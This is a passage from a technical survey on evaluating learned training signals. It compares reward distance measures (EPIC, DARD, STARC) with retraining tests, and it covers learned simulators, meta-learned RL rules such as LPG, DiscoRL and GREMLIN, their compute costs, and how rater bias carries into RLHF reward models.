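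For example, an agent in a two-room environment can stay or cross at each step, with $\gamma = 0.5$. The "arrival" reward gives 1 for every step that ends in room 2. A second reward adds shaping to the arrival reward, with potential 0 in room 1 and 2 in room 2. A third, "crossing", gives 1 only for moving from room 1 to room 2.

| Move | Arrival | Shaped arrival | Crossing | $C$(arrival) | $C$(shaped) | $C$(crossing) |
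|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

The shaped reward averages 1 for moves out of room 1, −1 for moves out of room 2, and 0 overall. For the move from room 2 to room 1, the formula gives $-2 + 0.5 \times 1 - (-1) - 0 = -0.5$, the same as for the plain arrival reward.

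Without the first step, the distance from arrival would be 0.38 for the shaped reward and 0.46 for crossing, so the two would look about equally wrong. With it, EPIC gives distances of 0 and 0.53. Crossing does differ from arrival, since the best behavior under arrival is to stay in room 2 and the best under crossing is to go back and forth. But the result also depends on the coverage. If the coverage includes only moves that start in room 1, and the first step is unchanged, the distance between arrival and crossing is also 0.

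Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the loss from optimizing the wrong reward. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the best policies under $R_1$ and $R_2$, and $G_1$ is the return under $R_1$, then

$$G_1(\pi_1) - G_1(\pi_2) \leq \frac{16K\,\lVert R_1\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2).$$

Here $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the reward, and $K$ grows when the policies make transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. In a 10x10 grid with four actions, uniform coverage of every conceivable transition could require a $K$ of 40,000. The guarantee is then almost useless, so the case for using EPIC in practice rests on experiments.

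### EPIC distances and trained agents

In the main experiment, a point moves around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards by regression on true reward values, from preference comparisons, and with two versions of Fu and colleagues' adversarial method. They also built a reward, called Mirage, to defeat their own measure. It equals the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table shows each reward's distance from the true reward under three kinds of coverage, and the mean true return of nine new agents.

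| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | New agents' return | Return with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
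| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Small EPIC distances went with good returns for the four learned rewards, even after the wall moved. EPIC also detected a problem with the two adversarial rewards that the co-trained agents' scores did not show. Those agents scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as agents trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on either adversarial reward failed badly.

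The distance can miss flaws in a reward, as it did with Mirage. With random or expert coverage, Mirage had a smaller distance to the true reward than any of the learned rewards, yet it trained agents about as badly as the worst of them. Neither policy often visits the misleading spot, but a new agent searching for high reward can find that spot. The mixture, which switches between expert and random actions, did visit it, and the distance rose to 0.397.

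EPIC takes little compute. In a simpler task, Gleave and colleagues computed all the distances among a set of hand-written rewards in under two hours, or in 17 seconds at lower precision. They recommend reporting EPIC distances in addition to results from trained agents. Gleave also co-wrote the paper in which McKinney and colleagues call for more retraining.

### DARD and feasible transitions

EPIC's first step pairs states at random, so it asks the learned reward to score impossible moves, such as a robot teleporting across a room. The reward network never saw such moves in training, and its outputs there may be arbitrary. Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose next states that could actually follow:

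$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where $S'$ follows from $s$ and $S''$ follows from $s'$. The last term can still pair states that don't quite fit together, but they are much closer to possible moves than EPIC's. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC.

The difference mattered for Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target. Agents trained on a regression reward scored 82.3, about the same as with the true reward, while those trained on a preference reward scored only 32.8. With random-action coverage, EPIC placed the preference reward slightly closer to the true reward (0.165) than the regression reward (0.182). DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the regression reward.

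But DARD's two distances are very close even though the returns are not. In the bouncing-balls task, agents trained on a preference reward at a larger distance, 0.110, earned only about 10% less return than agents trained on the regression reward. A distance threshold chosen on one task would therefore be useless on the other.

DARD is also less reliable when neighbouring transitions have nearly equal rewards, because noise in the reward network then dominates the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues found this in Gleave and colleagues' maze, where a reward learned by regression had a DARD distance of 0.195 and an EPIC distance of 0.015. When they made each time step five times longer, so that rewards differed more between steps, the DARD distance fell to 0.016. They treat the high value as an error, though in their runs agents trained on that reward scored worse than agents trained on the true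 one (−8.0 compared with −4.7).

In another test, they drew 128 random rewards for Reacher and trained a policy on each. Policies trained on rewards with smaller DARD distances generally got higher true returns. Some rewards had small distances but led to poor returns, mostly because they gave credit almost entirely for reaching the target and little guidance on the way. Earlier experiments suggested that longer training would have fixed this. A distance that ignores shaping can't predict such failures, because policies often need shaping to learn from a reward.

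DARD compares rewards only on feasible transitions. The unrealistic transitions that EPIC also includes may become possible if the environment changes, so DARD suits cases where the dynamics will stay the same.

### What STARC guarantees

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with stronger guarantees. Their first step also removes differences in how a reward is spread over the possible next states, since only the average affects a policy's expected return. One version is

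$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb E_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V^\pi$ is the expected return of some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. The method then divides each result by its size and measures how far apart the two are.

Suppose the learned reward rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. With $J$ for expected true return and $d$ for the STARC distance,

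$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \leq U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\,d,$$

where the constant $U$ is the same for all pairs of rewards in that environment. This covers any two policies, whereas Gleave and colleagues' bound covers only the best ones. There is also a lower bound of the same form. For some pair of policies that the learned reward puts in the wrong order, the loss is at least a fixed multiple of $d$. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. EPIC lacks this property and can give a positive distance to rewards that rank every policy identically.

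Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with the loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version above. Measuring size differently raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. They calculated the loss from optimal policies, so these correlations don't reflect anything that happens while a neural network learns. The proofs also require a finite number of states and actions.

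In larger environments the distance has to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far off. In Reacher, the true reward and a shaped copy of it should have distance 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second, lesser target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. These estimates put the rewards in the right order, but someone who saw only the 0.90 would have wrongly rejected the shaped copy.

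The lower bound implies that a harmful pair of policies exists, but a particular learner may never have to choose between them, so the bound does not predict failure for that learner either.

### A larger distance without worse agents

McKinney and colleagues found that EPIC and retraining disagreed in their 10x10 grid. They measured each learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward with two kinds of coverage, one uniform over feasible transitions and the other taken from a near-optimal policy with extra randomness. The distance began to rise after the co-trained agent had trained for 400,000 steps, but new agents trained on the learned rewards did not get significantly worse.

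One likely reason is that the agent only has to reach one corner, so errors elsewhere in the grid don't change its route unless they make another cell look better than the corner. EPIC still counts those errors. The increase is a false alarm for someone who will retrain only in the same grid, but the errors could matter to someone who later moves the goal or blocks the usual path.

In HalfCheetah, by contrast, longer training harmed new agents. That result would be a more useful test of EPIC, but McKinney and colleagues report no EPIC distances for it.

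### Realistic simulated people as training partners

Robots often learn by interacting with simulated people, because practice with real people is slow and can be dangerous. Simulated people fitted to data are also a learned training signal, and the usual way to check them without training a robot is to measure how closely their behaviour resembles the data. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, tested whether this resemblance predicts how well robots trained with them perform.

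One study built eight models of motorway drivers and six models of a person handing over an object. It trained robot policies against each model with three random seeds, then scored them against every model of the same kind, refitted to separate data. These scores showed how good a training partner each realism measure would have selected. Regret runs from 0, if the measure picked the best partner, to 1, if it picked the worst.

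No measure worked reliably in both tasks. One averaged the differences between real and simulated behaviour in hand-picked features, such as speed and acceleration. It ranked the best partner first for driving but the worst partner first for handovers. The Fréchet distance, a standard comparison of generated and real data, ranked the worst handover partner first under all 14 ways of summarizing the movements. In driving, the partner it ranked first was nearly perfect in six of the nine settings with neural-network features, but poor in all seven settings with features from principal component analysis.

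Some unrealistic drivers were good training partners. Three neural-network driver models crashed in 45% to 63% of cases, while three models based on traffic rules almost never crashed. When the test drivers followed one of the rule-based models, robots trained against any of the neural networks did better than robots trained against that model itself. Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult partners make the policy more robust. But drivers that accelerated and steered at random crashed even more often and were poor partners, so difficulty alone wasn't enough.

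The final scores also came from simulated people. Five of the eight driver models used for testing were random or neural-network models, kinds that crashed often, so a high average partly reflects how well a policy copes with reckless traffic. The experiment doesn't establish which partners would best prepare a robot for real drivers, but it does show that resemblance to the data was an unreliable substitute for training a policy and testing it.

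### Learned simulators in WorldArena 2.0

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena 2.0*, trained policies inside learned simulators, which predict what a robot's camera will see after each action. They improved one pretrained robot policy by reinforcement learning in each of seven such simulators, then scored the resulting policies in RoboTwin 2.0, a conventional physics simulator. Predicted video doesn't come with a reward, so they repeated the training with three reward designs: a network trained on simulator data, a vision-language model acting as judge, and a measure of how similar the predicted image was to an image of the goal. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

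| Learned simulator | Bell, network | Bell, judge | Bell, similarity | Bottle, network | Bottle, judge | Bottle, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSora | 56.3 | 55.3 | 53.1 | 60.2 | 57.0 | 58.0 |
| IRASim | 53.1 | 53.5 | 50.8 | 61.3 | 59.0 | 59.4 |
| iVideoGPT | 52.5 | 48.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 58.6 | 60.9 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | 67.4 | 54.1 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 58.4 | 61.1 |
| RoboScape | 68.8 | 55.5 | 63.5 | 60.7 | 59.4 | 59.2 |
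| Ctrl-World | 69.5 | 66.8 | 69.9 | 70.7 | 65.0 | 66.0 |
| WoVR | 75.0 | 69.4 | 72.1 | 67.2 | 64.5 | 61.4 |

Before reinforcement learning, the policy succeeded 43.8% of the time at pressing a bell and 55.1% at adjusting a bottle. Training in RoboTwin itself raised these rates to 87.3% and 78.9%. With the network reward, WoVR achieved 72% of this improvement on the bell, and Ctrl-World achieved 66% on the bottle.

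WoVR led on the bell and Ctrl-World led on the bottle under every reward design. The rank correlations between designs ranged from 0.71 to 0.96 over both tasks together, from 0.93 to 0.96 for the bell alone, and from 0.64 to 0.79 for the bottle alone, where the order of the five weaker simulators changed a good deal. That order is less trustworthy than the first-place results because the five often differed by just a few points, each run used one seed, and Jin and colleagues reported the best checkpoint found on the evaluation episodes.

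This suggests that someone choosing among learned simulators could do less retraining by screening them all with one reward design that needs few resources, then testing only the leading candidates with the other designs. All the runs started from the same policy, however, so the study doesn't show whether a different learner would give the same ranking.

Picture quality was again a poor substitute. In a separate test, a network turned each model's predictions into robot actions. Genie Envisioner predicted touch-sensor images with a higher similarity score than Vidar (0.456 compared with 0.278), but it failed all ten attempts to insert an HDMI plug, while Vidar succeeded in seven.

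### Which check to run first

For a learned reward in a simulator where the true reward is known, a sensible order is:

1. Compute a distance for every candidate. EPIC suits a reward that people may use in changed environments, and DARD or STARC suits fixed ones. The transitions should come from random, expert and partly trained agents, and the comparison should include a shaped copy of the true reward and a random reward as reference points.
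2. Set aside candidates that are about as far from the true reward as the random one is, under every kind of coverage. Small differences between the others are a poor reason to reject any of them.
3. Train the intended learner on the true reward. If it fails, change the learner or add shaping before testing any candidate.
4. Train one new agent on each remaining candidate, and record its predicted and true returns.

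Full retraining, with several learned signals and held-out learners, is worthwhile when a candidate passes these checks and someone plans to train new agents on it, or when the checks give conflicting results for an important candidate. If the distance is small but an agent trained on the candidate fails, the cause could be a loophole outside the chosen transitions, a reward that is hard to learn from, or an unlucky run. Training more agents would help to tell these apart.

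Measuring the distance between rewards cannot replace training a learner, because a learner searching for high reward may reach situations that nobody thought to include in the comparison. A distance also requires a second reward to compare against. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances for offline evaluation when the data include true rewards, but they rarely do when the reward is learned from people. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest group that agrees, but rewards can agree because they share a mistake. For language models, accuracy benchmarks and reward variance can screen out some bad candidates. To find out what behavior a reward learned from people produces, someone still has to train a new agent on it and have people judge what the agent does.

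## Producing signals that teach many kinds of learner

Most of the signals that failed retraining tests came from methods with some other objective. McKinney and colleagues fitted reward networks to predict comparisons, and Cazenavette and colleagues adjusted images until one kind of network followed a recorded path. The most direct remedy is to optimize the signal for the success of many newly initialized learners:

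$$s^* = \arg\max_s \ \mathbb E_{A \sim p}\big[V(T_A(s))\big],$$

where $p$ is a distribution over learners and $V(T_A(s))$ is, as before, the score of learner $A$ after training on signal $s$. An inner loop trains a learner on the current signal, and an outer loop changes the signal to improve the trained learner's score. Wang and colleagues' original distillation method already has this form, but with a distribution $p$ that contains only random starts of one architecture.

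Each evaluation of this objective is a small retraining run, so the method takes a lot of compute. It also needs a criterion that a computer can evaluate thousands of times.

### The optimal reward problem

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) posed this problem for rewards. It distinguishes the reward an agent is trained on from the measure its designer uses to judge the agent. The optimal reward is the one whose learners do best by the designer's measure. It can differ from that measure because an agent with limited time may learn faster from a reward that also encourages useful exploration. Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively for good rewards, which restricted them to simple ones, such as a preference for certain objects.

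*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* replaces the search with gradients. Its objective covers an agent's whole lifetime, meaning all of its training, which can last thousands of episodes. The lifetime return adds up the true rewards across every episode, $G^{\text{life}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1}$, and the reward network's weights $\eta$ should maximize

$$J(\eta) = \mathbb E_{\theta_0, \mathcal T}\big[\mathbb E_{\tau}[G^{\text{life}}]\big],$$

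where $\theta_0$ are the policy's random starting weights, $\mathcal T$ is a task drawn from a family of tasks, and $\tau$ is the history of the lifetime. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a task and a policy with new random weights.
2. Let the policy act for a few steps, then update it by policy gradient, using only the learned reward.
3. After five such updates, change the reward network's weights in the direction that would have led to a higher lifetime return.
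4. Update a second network that predicts how much true reward the rest of the lifetime will bring.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the lifetime ends, then return to step 1.

The gradient in step 3 is

$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb E\big[G^{\text{life}}_t \, \nabla_{\theta_t} \log \pi_{\theta_t}(a_t \mid s_t)\, \nabla_\eta \theta_t\big].$$

The last factor measures how the reward network's weights affected the policy's weights through the updates. The other two factors form an ordinary policy gradient for the true return. Computing the last factor over a full lifetime would require differentiating through thousands of updates, so the algorithm differentiates through only five and uses the predictions from step 4 in place of what comes later.

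In one test environment, a small room contains objects A, B and C. At the start of each lifetime, the environment draws a value between −1 and 1 for A, between −0.5 and 0 for B, and between 0 and 0.5 for C. These values stay fixed for 50 episodes, and each episode ends when the agent touches an object. An agent that always goes to C earns 0.25 per episode on average. An agent that tries A, then C, and then stays with the better one earns about 0.40 per episode on average from the third episode on. An objective that counts only the current episode penalizes trying A whenever A turns out badly, but the lifetime return also includes the later rewards the agent earns by knowing A's value.

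The learned reward led new agents to follow nearly this strategy. It encouraged them to try A and C early on and then favoured whichever was better, while discouraging B throughout. It could do this because the reward network reads the whole history of the agent's lifetime. The method did much worse without that history, and using the episode return instead of the lifetime return hurt performance in three of the four environments.

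The history includes the true rewards received so far, so every new agent needs an environment that supplies true rewards. A learned reward that uses this history can speed up learning when the true reward is known, but it can't replace a true reward that is unknown.

### New actions and a new algorithm

The researchers then froze the learned reward and changed the agents in three tests. They swapped the left and right actions and the up and down actions, added four diagonal moves, and replaced the actor-critic agents used during reward learning with Q-learning agents, which estimate the value of each action instead of adjusting a policy directly. The reward remained useful in all three. The paper reports learning curves but no final scores, so the results are better evidence that the reward transfers than of the size of any transfer gap.

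For comparison, the researchers also transferred policies. MAML learns starting weights that adapt to a task after a few updates, and RL² trains a recurrent policy that retains memory throughout its lifetime. With the original actions, RL² did better than agents trained on the learned reward because its policy could already move around, although those agents eventually came close to it and overtook MAML. With the swapped actions, both transferred policies did poorly. Neither could be used with the extra actions or with Q-learning.

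Swapping the actions is an easier test for a reward than for a policy. A newly initialized policy has not yet learned which output means left, so the swap can harm it only if the reward depends on the action labels. The researchers attribute their result to the reward responding to changes in the agent's state. Q-learning is a stronger test because it changes how the agent uses each reward. But this test took place in one small room, so it doesn't show whether the reward would work with a different algorithm on a harder task.

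### Synthetic environments

Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, learned the whole environment instead of just its reward. Their synthetic environment is a small neural network that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and a reward. Agents train entirely inside it, and the researchers then score them in the real environment.

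They avoided differentiating through the agent's training by using an evolution strategy. In each round, the method makes 16 noisy copies of the network's weights, $\psi_i = \psi + \epsilon_i$, trains a new agent in each copy, and scores each agent over ten real episodes. With $F_i$ as the score, $n$ as the number of copies and $\sigma$ as the size of the noise, it then updates

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_i F_i\,\epsilon_i,$$

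where $\alpha$ is the step size. The weights move towards the copies whose agents did best. The method needs only the scores, so any learning algorithm can go in the inner loop.

The agents in the inner loop used double DQN (DDQN), a form of Q-learning with a neural network. The researchers tested two versions of the experiment, one where all these agents had the same settings and one where their learning rate, batch size, number of layers and layer width varied randomly. They learned 40 environments in each version and trained ten new agents with random settings in each environment. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole for up to 200 steps, environments learned with fixed settings gave clearly the worst results, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to those settings. Agents trained reliably in environments learned with varied settings, and needed fewer steps than in the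 real environment.

The table shows the average number of training steps for environments learned with varied settings. Dueling DDQN differs from DDQN in the structure of its value network, while TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, differs much more.

| Task | New agent | Steps in the synthetic environment | Steps in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | DDQN | 6,818 | 16,887 |
| CartPole | Dueling DDQN | 6,781 | 12,745 |
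| CartPole | TD3, five selected environments | 6,287 | 17,874 |
| Acrobot | Dueling DDQN | 18,376 | 29,531 |
| Acrobot | TD3, five selected environments | 14,408 | 80,837 |

The environments worked well for dueling DDQN, but transfer to TD3 was limited. The TD3 results cover only five environments, which the researchers chose because TD3 agents did well in them. On CartPole, agents trained in those five scored 187, while agents trained in the real environment scored 152. On Acrobot, many TD3 runs failed, and the mean score was −343, far below the −100 that counts as solving the task. The Acrobot agents used far fewer training steps, but this is weak evidence of faster learning, because training in a synthetic environment stops when the agent's synthetic reward levels off, whether or not the agent has learned the real task.

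A control experiment shows how much the objective matters. Ferreira and colleagues trained networks of the same design to predict CartPole's next state and reward, using as much real data as the synthetic environments had needed. Their prediction error was only about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, yet agents trained in these networks scored 15 on average, compared with 191 for the synthetic environments. As with the learned robot simulators, accurate predictions did not guarantee a good training signal. The researchers did not establish why, but the networks may have overfitted to the recorded data.

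The synthetic environments also present the agent with a different range of states than the real one does, and their rewards vary more from step to step. These differences may steer the agent towards the situations that matter.

The same paper applies the method to reward networks, which leave the real environment in place and add to its reward or replace it. The objective was for agents to solve the task in as few training steps as possible. Rewards learned with Q-learning could train agents that used SARSA, a close relative, and rewards learned with TD3 could train PPO agents on MountainCar and HalfCheetah. Networks that added to the true reward were more dependable than those that replaced it. In two of the simpler tasks, new kinds of agents learned well from some of the rewards at first and then got worse. Stopping early avoids this, but knowing when to stop requires tracking the true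 score.

In HalfCheetah, the versions of the reward that trained agents fastest produced returns that levelled off at about 3,000. The objective treated the task as solved at that return, so the outer loop did not favour rewards that would improve agents further.

### Learned Policy Gradient and DiscoRL

Oh and colleagues called their 2020 update rule, which can train agents of any architecture, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). For each state, the agent outputs action probabilities $\pi$ and a vector $y$ of 30 numbers that has no fixed meaning. A recurrent network reads 20 steps of experience backwards and produces targets $\hat\pi$ and $\hat y$, and the agent's weights $\theta$ change according to

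$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb E\big[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - c\,\nabla_\theta D(y, \hat y)\big].$$

The first term makes the chosen action more likely when $\hat\pi$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. The second term moves the agent's prediction towards $\hat y$, where $D$ measures the difference between them and $c$ sets the term's strength. The predictions were meaningless at first, but during training the rule came to use them much as hand-designed algorithms use estimates of future reward.

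The outer loop trained this rule on 960 agents at a time in 15 kinds of toy environment. Most of those agents were lookup tables updated by plain gradient descent, and the rest were small neural networks updated with Adam. The researchers then froze the rule and used it to train much larger convolutional networks on Atari games. These agents beat human scores on 14 of the 57 games. LPG did worse overall than the better hand-designed algorithms, though it beat one of them, A2C, on a few games.

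This is a large change of learner and environment at once, but the researchers chose the rule and its settings based on results on Breakout and Boxing, two of the 57 games. They also added a baseline term for Atari that slightly improved performance.

LPG did better on Atari as the number of toy environments grew. The choice of environments matters too. In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) selected grid-world levels where the learned rule fell furthest behind a reference algorithm. The resulting rule, GROOVE, did significantly better on Atari than LPG, although both had trained only on grid worlds.

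DiscoRL, which Oh and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, uses complex games for the outer loop instead of toy environments. They trained one version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. They then froze it and used it to train new agents on two unseen collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. Adding those collections to the training set produced Disco103. They tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were in neither training set. DiscoRL matched or beat leading hand-designed algorithms on a number of benchmarks. It also worked in environments with very different observations and actions, and for much larger agents. Oh and colleagues released Disco103's weights, so anyone can run a retraining test on it.

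### GREMLIN

Gaspard, an independent researcher, ran one such test in November 2026 while studying whether randomly generated games could replace human-designed ones in the outer loop. In these games, neural networks with random weights determine what each action does and how much reward it earns. Gaspard selected 16 games from those on which double DQN beat simple policies, such as always choosing the same action. A single discovery run on these games, using DiscoRL's procedure with 32 agents at a time, produced a rule called GREMLIN.

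Gaspard then froze the rule and trained new agents on 26 games: the 16 training games, four generated games set aside for testing, and six human-designed games. GREMLIN had a higher mean score than the untrained rule on all 26. DQN, the hand-designed baseline, did better than GREMLIN on all but one. The table gives the results for the human-designed games, with standard deviations over five agents. The last column uses the untrained rule as the floor and DQN as the ceiling.

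| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN | GREMLIN, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 ± 1 | −227 ± 153 | −97 ± 3 | −82 ± 3 | 0.65 |
| LunarLander | −185 ± 11 | 47 ± 23 | 94 ± 25 | 188 ± 74 | 0.62 |
| Breakout | 1.4 ± 0.1 | 3.5 ± 2.8 | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 9.2 ± 1.1 | 0.27 |
| Space Invaders | 150 ± 6 | 178 ± 139 | 220 ± 57 | 297 ± 46 | 0.19 |
| Qbert | 161 ± 10 | 282 ± 133 | 874 ± 467 | 409 ± 116 | 0.49 |
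| Seaquest | 75 ± 3 | 189 ± 26 | 441 ± 94 | 389 ± 185 | 0.37 |

GREMLIN's results varied widely between seeds, with large standard deviations for Acrobot and Space Invaders. All the agents used the same small network apart from the numbers of inputs and actions, so the experiment tests GREMLIN on new environments much more than on new learner designs.

Disco103, however, was tested on agents with a different design from those used to discover it. Oh and colleagues discovered the rule with convolutional networks that learn from images, while Gaspard's agents had two small dense layers and read the Atari console's memory directly. Disco103 beat DQN on Qbert and Seaquest and came close to it on Acrobot, but on Breakout it barely improved on the untrained rule. Breakout was among the games used to discover Disco103, so an unfamiliar game can't be the reason. The cause could be the new kind of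 agent, the short training time of 4 million steps, or the learning rate, which was the same for all the learned rules.

### Pools and priors for distilled images

The matching remedy in dataset distillation is to draw the source network from a pool of several architectures, which could include networks with and without normalization. FRePo's pool contains only one architecture.

Zhou and colleagues warned that mixing architectures could make training unstable, and Oh and colleagues found a similar problem with LPG. When learning rates were fixed, the rule received contradictory gradients from different environments, because it had to make smaller updates where an agent's learning rate was relatively high. They solved this by letting the outer loop choose settings for each environment separately. A mixed pool of image networks would probably need something similar, such as dividing each architecture's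 loss by its typical size so that no single architecture dominates.

Using a variety of teachers doesn't by itself guarantee a better signal. In Zhao and colleagues' ImageNet grid, an EfficientNet-B0 student averaged 47.1% over the six teachers but reached 56.3% with labels from ShuffleNet-V2 alone. Choosing a teacher at random would have been worse, on average, than using the best one. Combining labels from several teachers might do better than either, but the grid doesn't test this.

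Another approach is to restrict what the images can contain. A method can write each image as $x = G(z)$, where $G$ is a pretrained image generator, and adjust only the input $z$ rather than individual pixels. This makes it hard to produce fine patterns that help only one architecture. The likely trade-off can be seen in Xia and colleagues' experiment with cat images, where passing finished images through a generative model lowered accuracy on the source network but raised it on others. D³HR goes further and leaves the source network out of image generation.

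A generator also adds information from its own training images, so any gain needs to be compared with Xia and colleagues' control, which passes random real photographs through the same generator.

LPG and state-only rewards both limit what the training signal can depend on. Such limits require no extra training runs, but they can remove something learners need, such as HalfCheetah's penalty for large actions.

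### What it costs

Producing a signal in this way can take from a few hours on ordinary processors to days on a very large cluster. The table gives the compute for one signal. The figures for GREMLIN and Disco103 come from Gaspard, who warns against comparing them directly because the hardware and workloads differ.

| Signal | Compute for one signal |
|---|---|
| Synthetic CartPole environment | 16 processor cores for 5–6 hours |
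| Reward network for HalfCheetah | 16 processor cores for about 28 hours |
| LPG | 16 TPU-v2 cores for about 24 hours |
| GREMLIN | about 616 GPU-hours |
| Disco103 | 2,048 TPU-v3 cores for 60 hours |

Producing a signal is worth this effort only if enough people reuse it. For CartPole, 200 rounds with 16 agents and ten test episodes per agent come to 32,000 real episodes. If every episode lasted the full 200 steps, that would be 6.4 million steps, enough to train about 380 DDQN agents directly. Fifty rounds were often enough, which lowers the figure to about 95 agents. For HalfCheetah, 16 cores were too few to learn synthetic environments.

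The computation required also makes it hard to test the method behind a signal. Ten discovery runs at Disco103's scale would take more than 1.2 million TPU core-hours. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) mentions experiments of this general kind that required thousands of TPU-months. In that paper, Goldie, Wang and colleagues found that language models can propose effective reinforcement learning algorithms after relatively few trials if they start from a good existing one. Searches with language models typically evaluate tens of candidates, compared with 30,000 in the search that found the optimizer Lion.

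For rewards learned from people, the main difficulty would be collecting enough human judgments. Fifty rounds with 16 agents each, as in Ferreira and colleagues' reward networks, produce 800 trained agents. If people needed ten comparisons to judge each agent, they would make 8,000 comparisons, four times as many as McKinney and colleagues collected in a HalfCheetah run. It would take less human effort to restart the agent several times during reward learning, with different designs, and have people compare clips from each restart. The comparisons would then cover the clumsy early behaviour that the longest HalfCheetah runs mostly missed. This suggestion follows from the proposed explanation of those failures and still needs to be tested in an experiment.

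### Keeping training and test learners apart

When the outer loop retrains learners, their scores become part of the signal's training objective. Testing the signal on a learner of the same design with a new seed can therefore reveal overfitting to particular starting weights, but not to the design. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They varied the agents' settings over the same ranges when learning the synthetic environments and when testing them, so their results show only that the environments tolerate variation within those ranges.

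GREMLIN's results show how much scores can differ between the two kinds of test, although its tests varied the games. The rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN on the four unused games from the same generator. Its normalized scores averaged 0.43 on the six human-designed games. The two scales have slightly different floors, but that can't account for such a large difference.

Ferreira and colleagues selected five environments using TD3's results, so TD3 is no longer a held-out learner for those five. Training new TD3 agents on them would show whether they really suit TD3, but not how well an environment learned with DDQN usually transfers to an actor-critic algorithm. The results for all 40 environments show that this transfer was limited.

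A sound design therefore needs three separate groups of learners for the outer loop, for choosing among finished signals, and for the final test. It should assign whole families of learners to each group, because similar learners such as DDQN and dueling DDQN make the test easy if one is used in training and the other in the test. If the signal is also meant for actor-critic agents, the design should reserve at least one actor-critic algorithm for the final test.

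With only a few families, researchers may not want to leave any out of training. They could produce several signals, leaving a different family out each time, and test each signal on the family it was trained without. With four families, this takes four production runs, plus a fifth if they also want a signal trained on all four. The first four runs would estimate how well the production method transfers to a new family. The fifth signal would probably be the most useful, but there would be no held-out family to test it on.

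## What a pass or a failure leaves undecided

Suppose SAC and PPO agents, with small and large networks, train on a frozen reward and all score close to their ceilings. This result shows only that these learners behaved well in this environment, by this criterion. The reward may still fail to capture the intended goal, and testing more learners of similar kinds may not reveal that failure.

### Flaws that every learner picks up

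Held-out learners expose a flaw only if some of them respond to it differently. A bias in the labels affects them all. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how a systematic shift in human raters' state can enter a reward model and then the policy. It considers the ideal policy under a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, which has the form

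$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose tired raters favour short answers, so the reward model adds $b$ to the score of every short answer. This multiplies the odds of a short answer by $e^{b/\lambda}$ for every starting policy. With $b = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the factor is 7.4. A policy that would have written short answers 10% of the time now writes them 45% of the time, and one that would have written them 1% of the time now writes them 7% of the time. Both policies have moved in the same wrong direction, and both may score well if the judges are equally tired.

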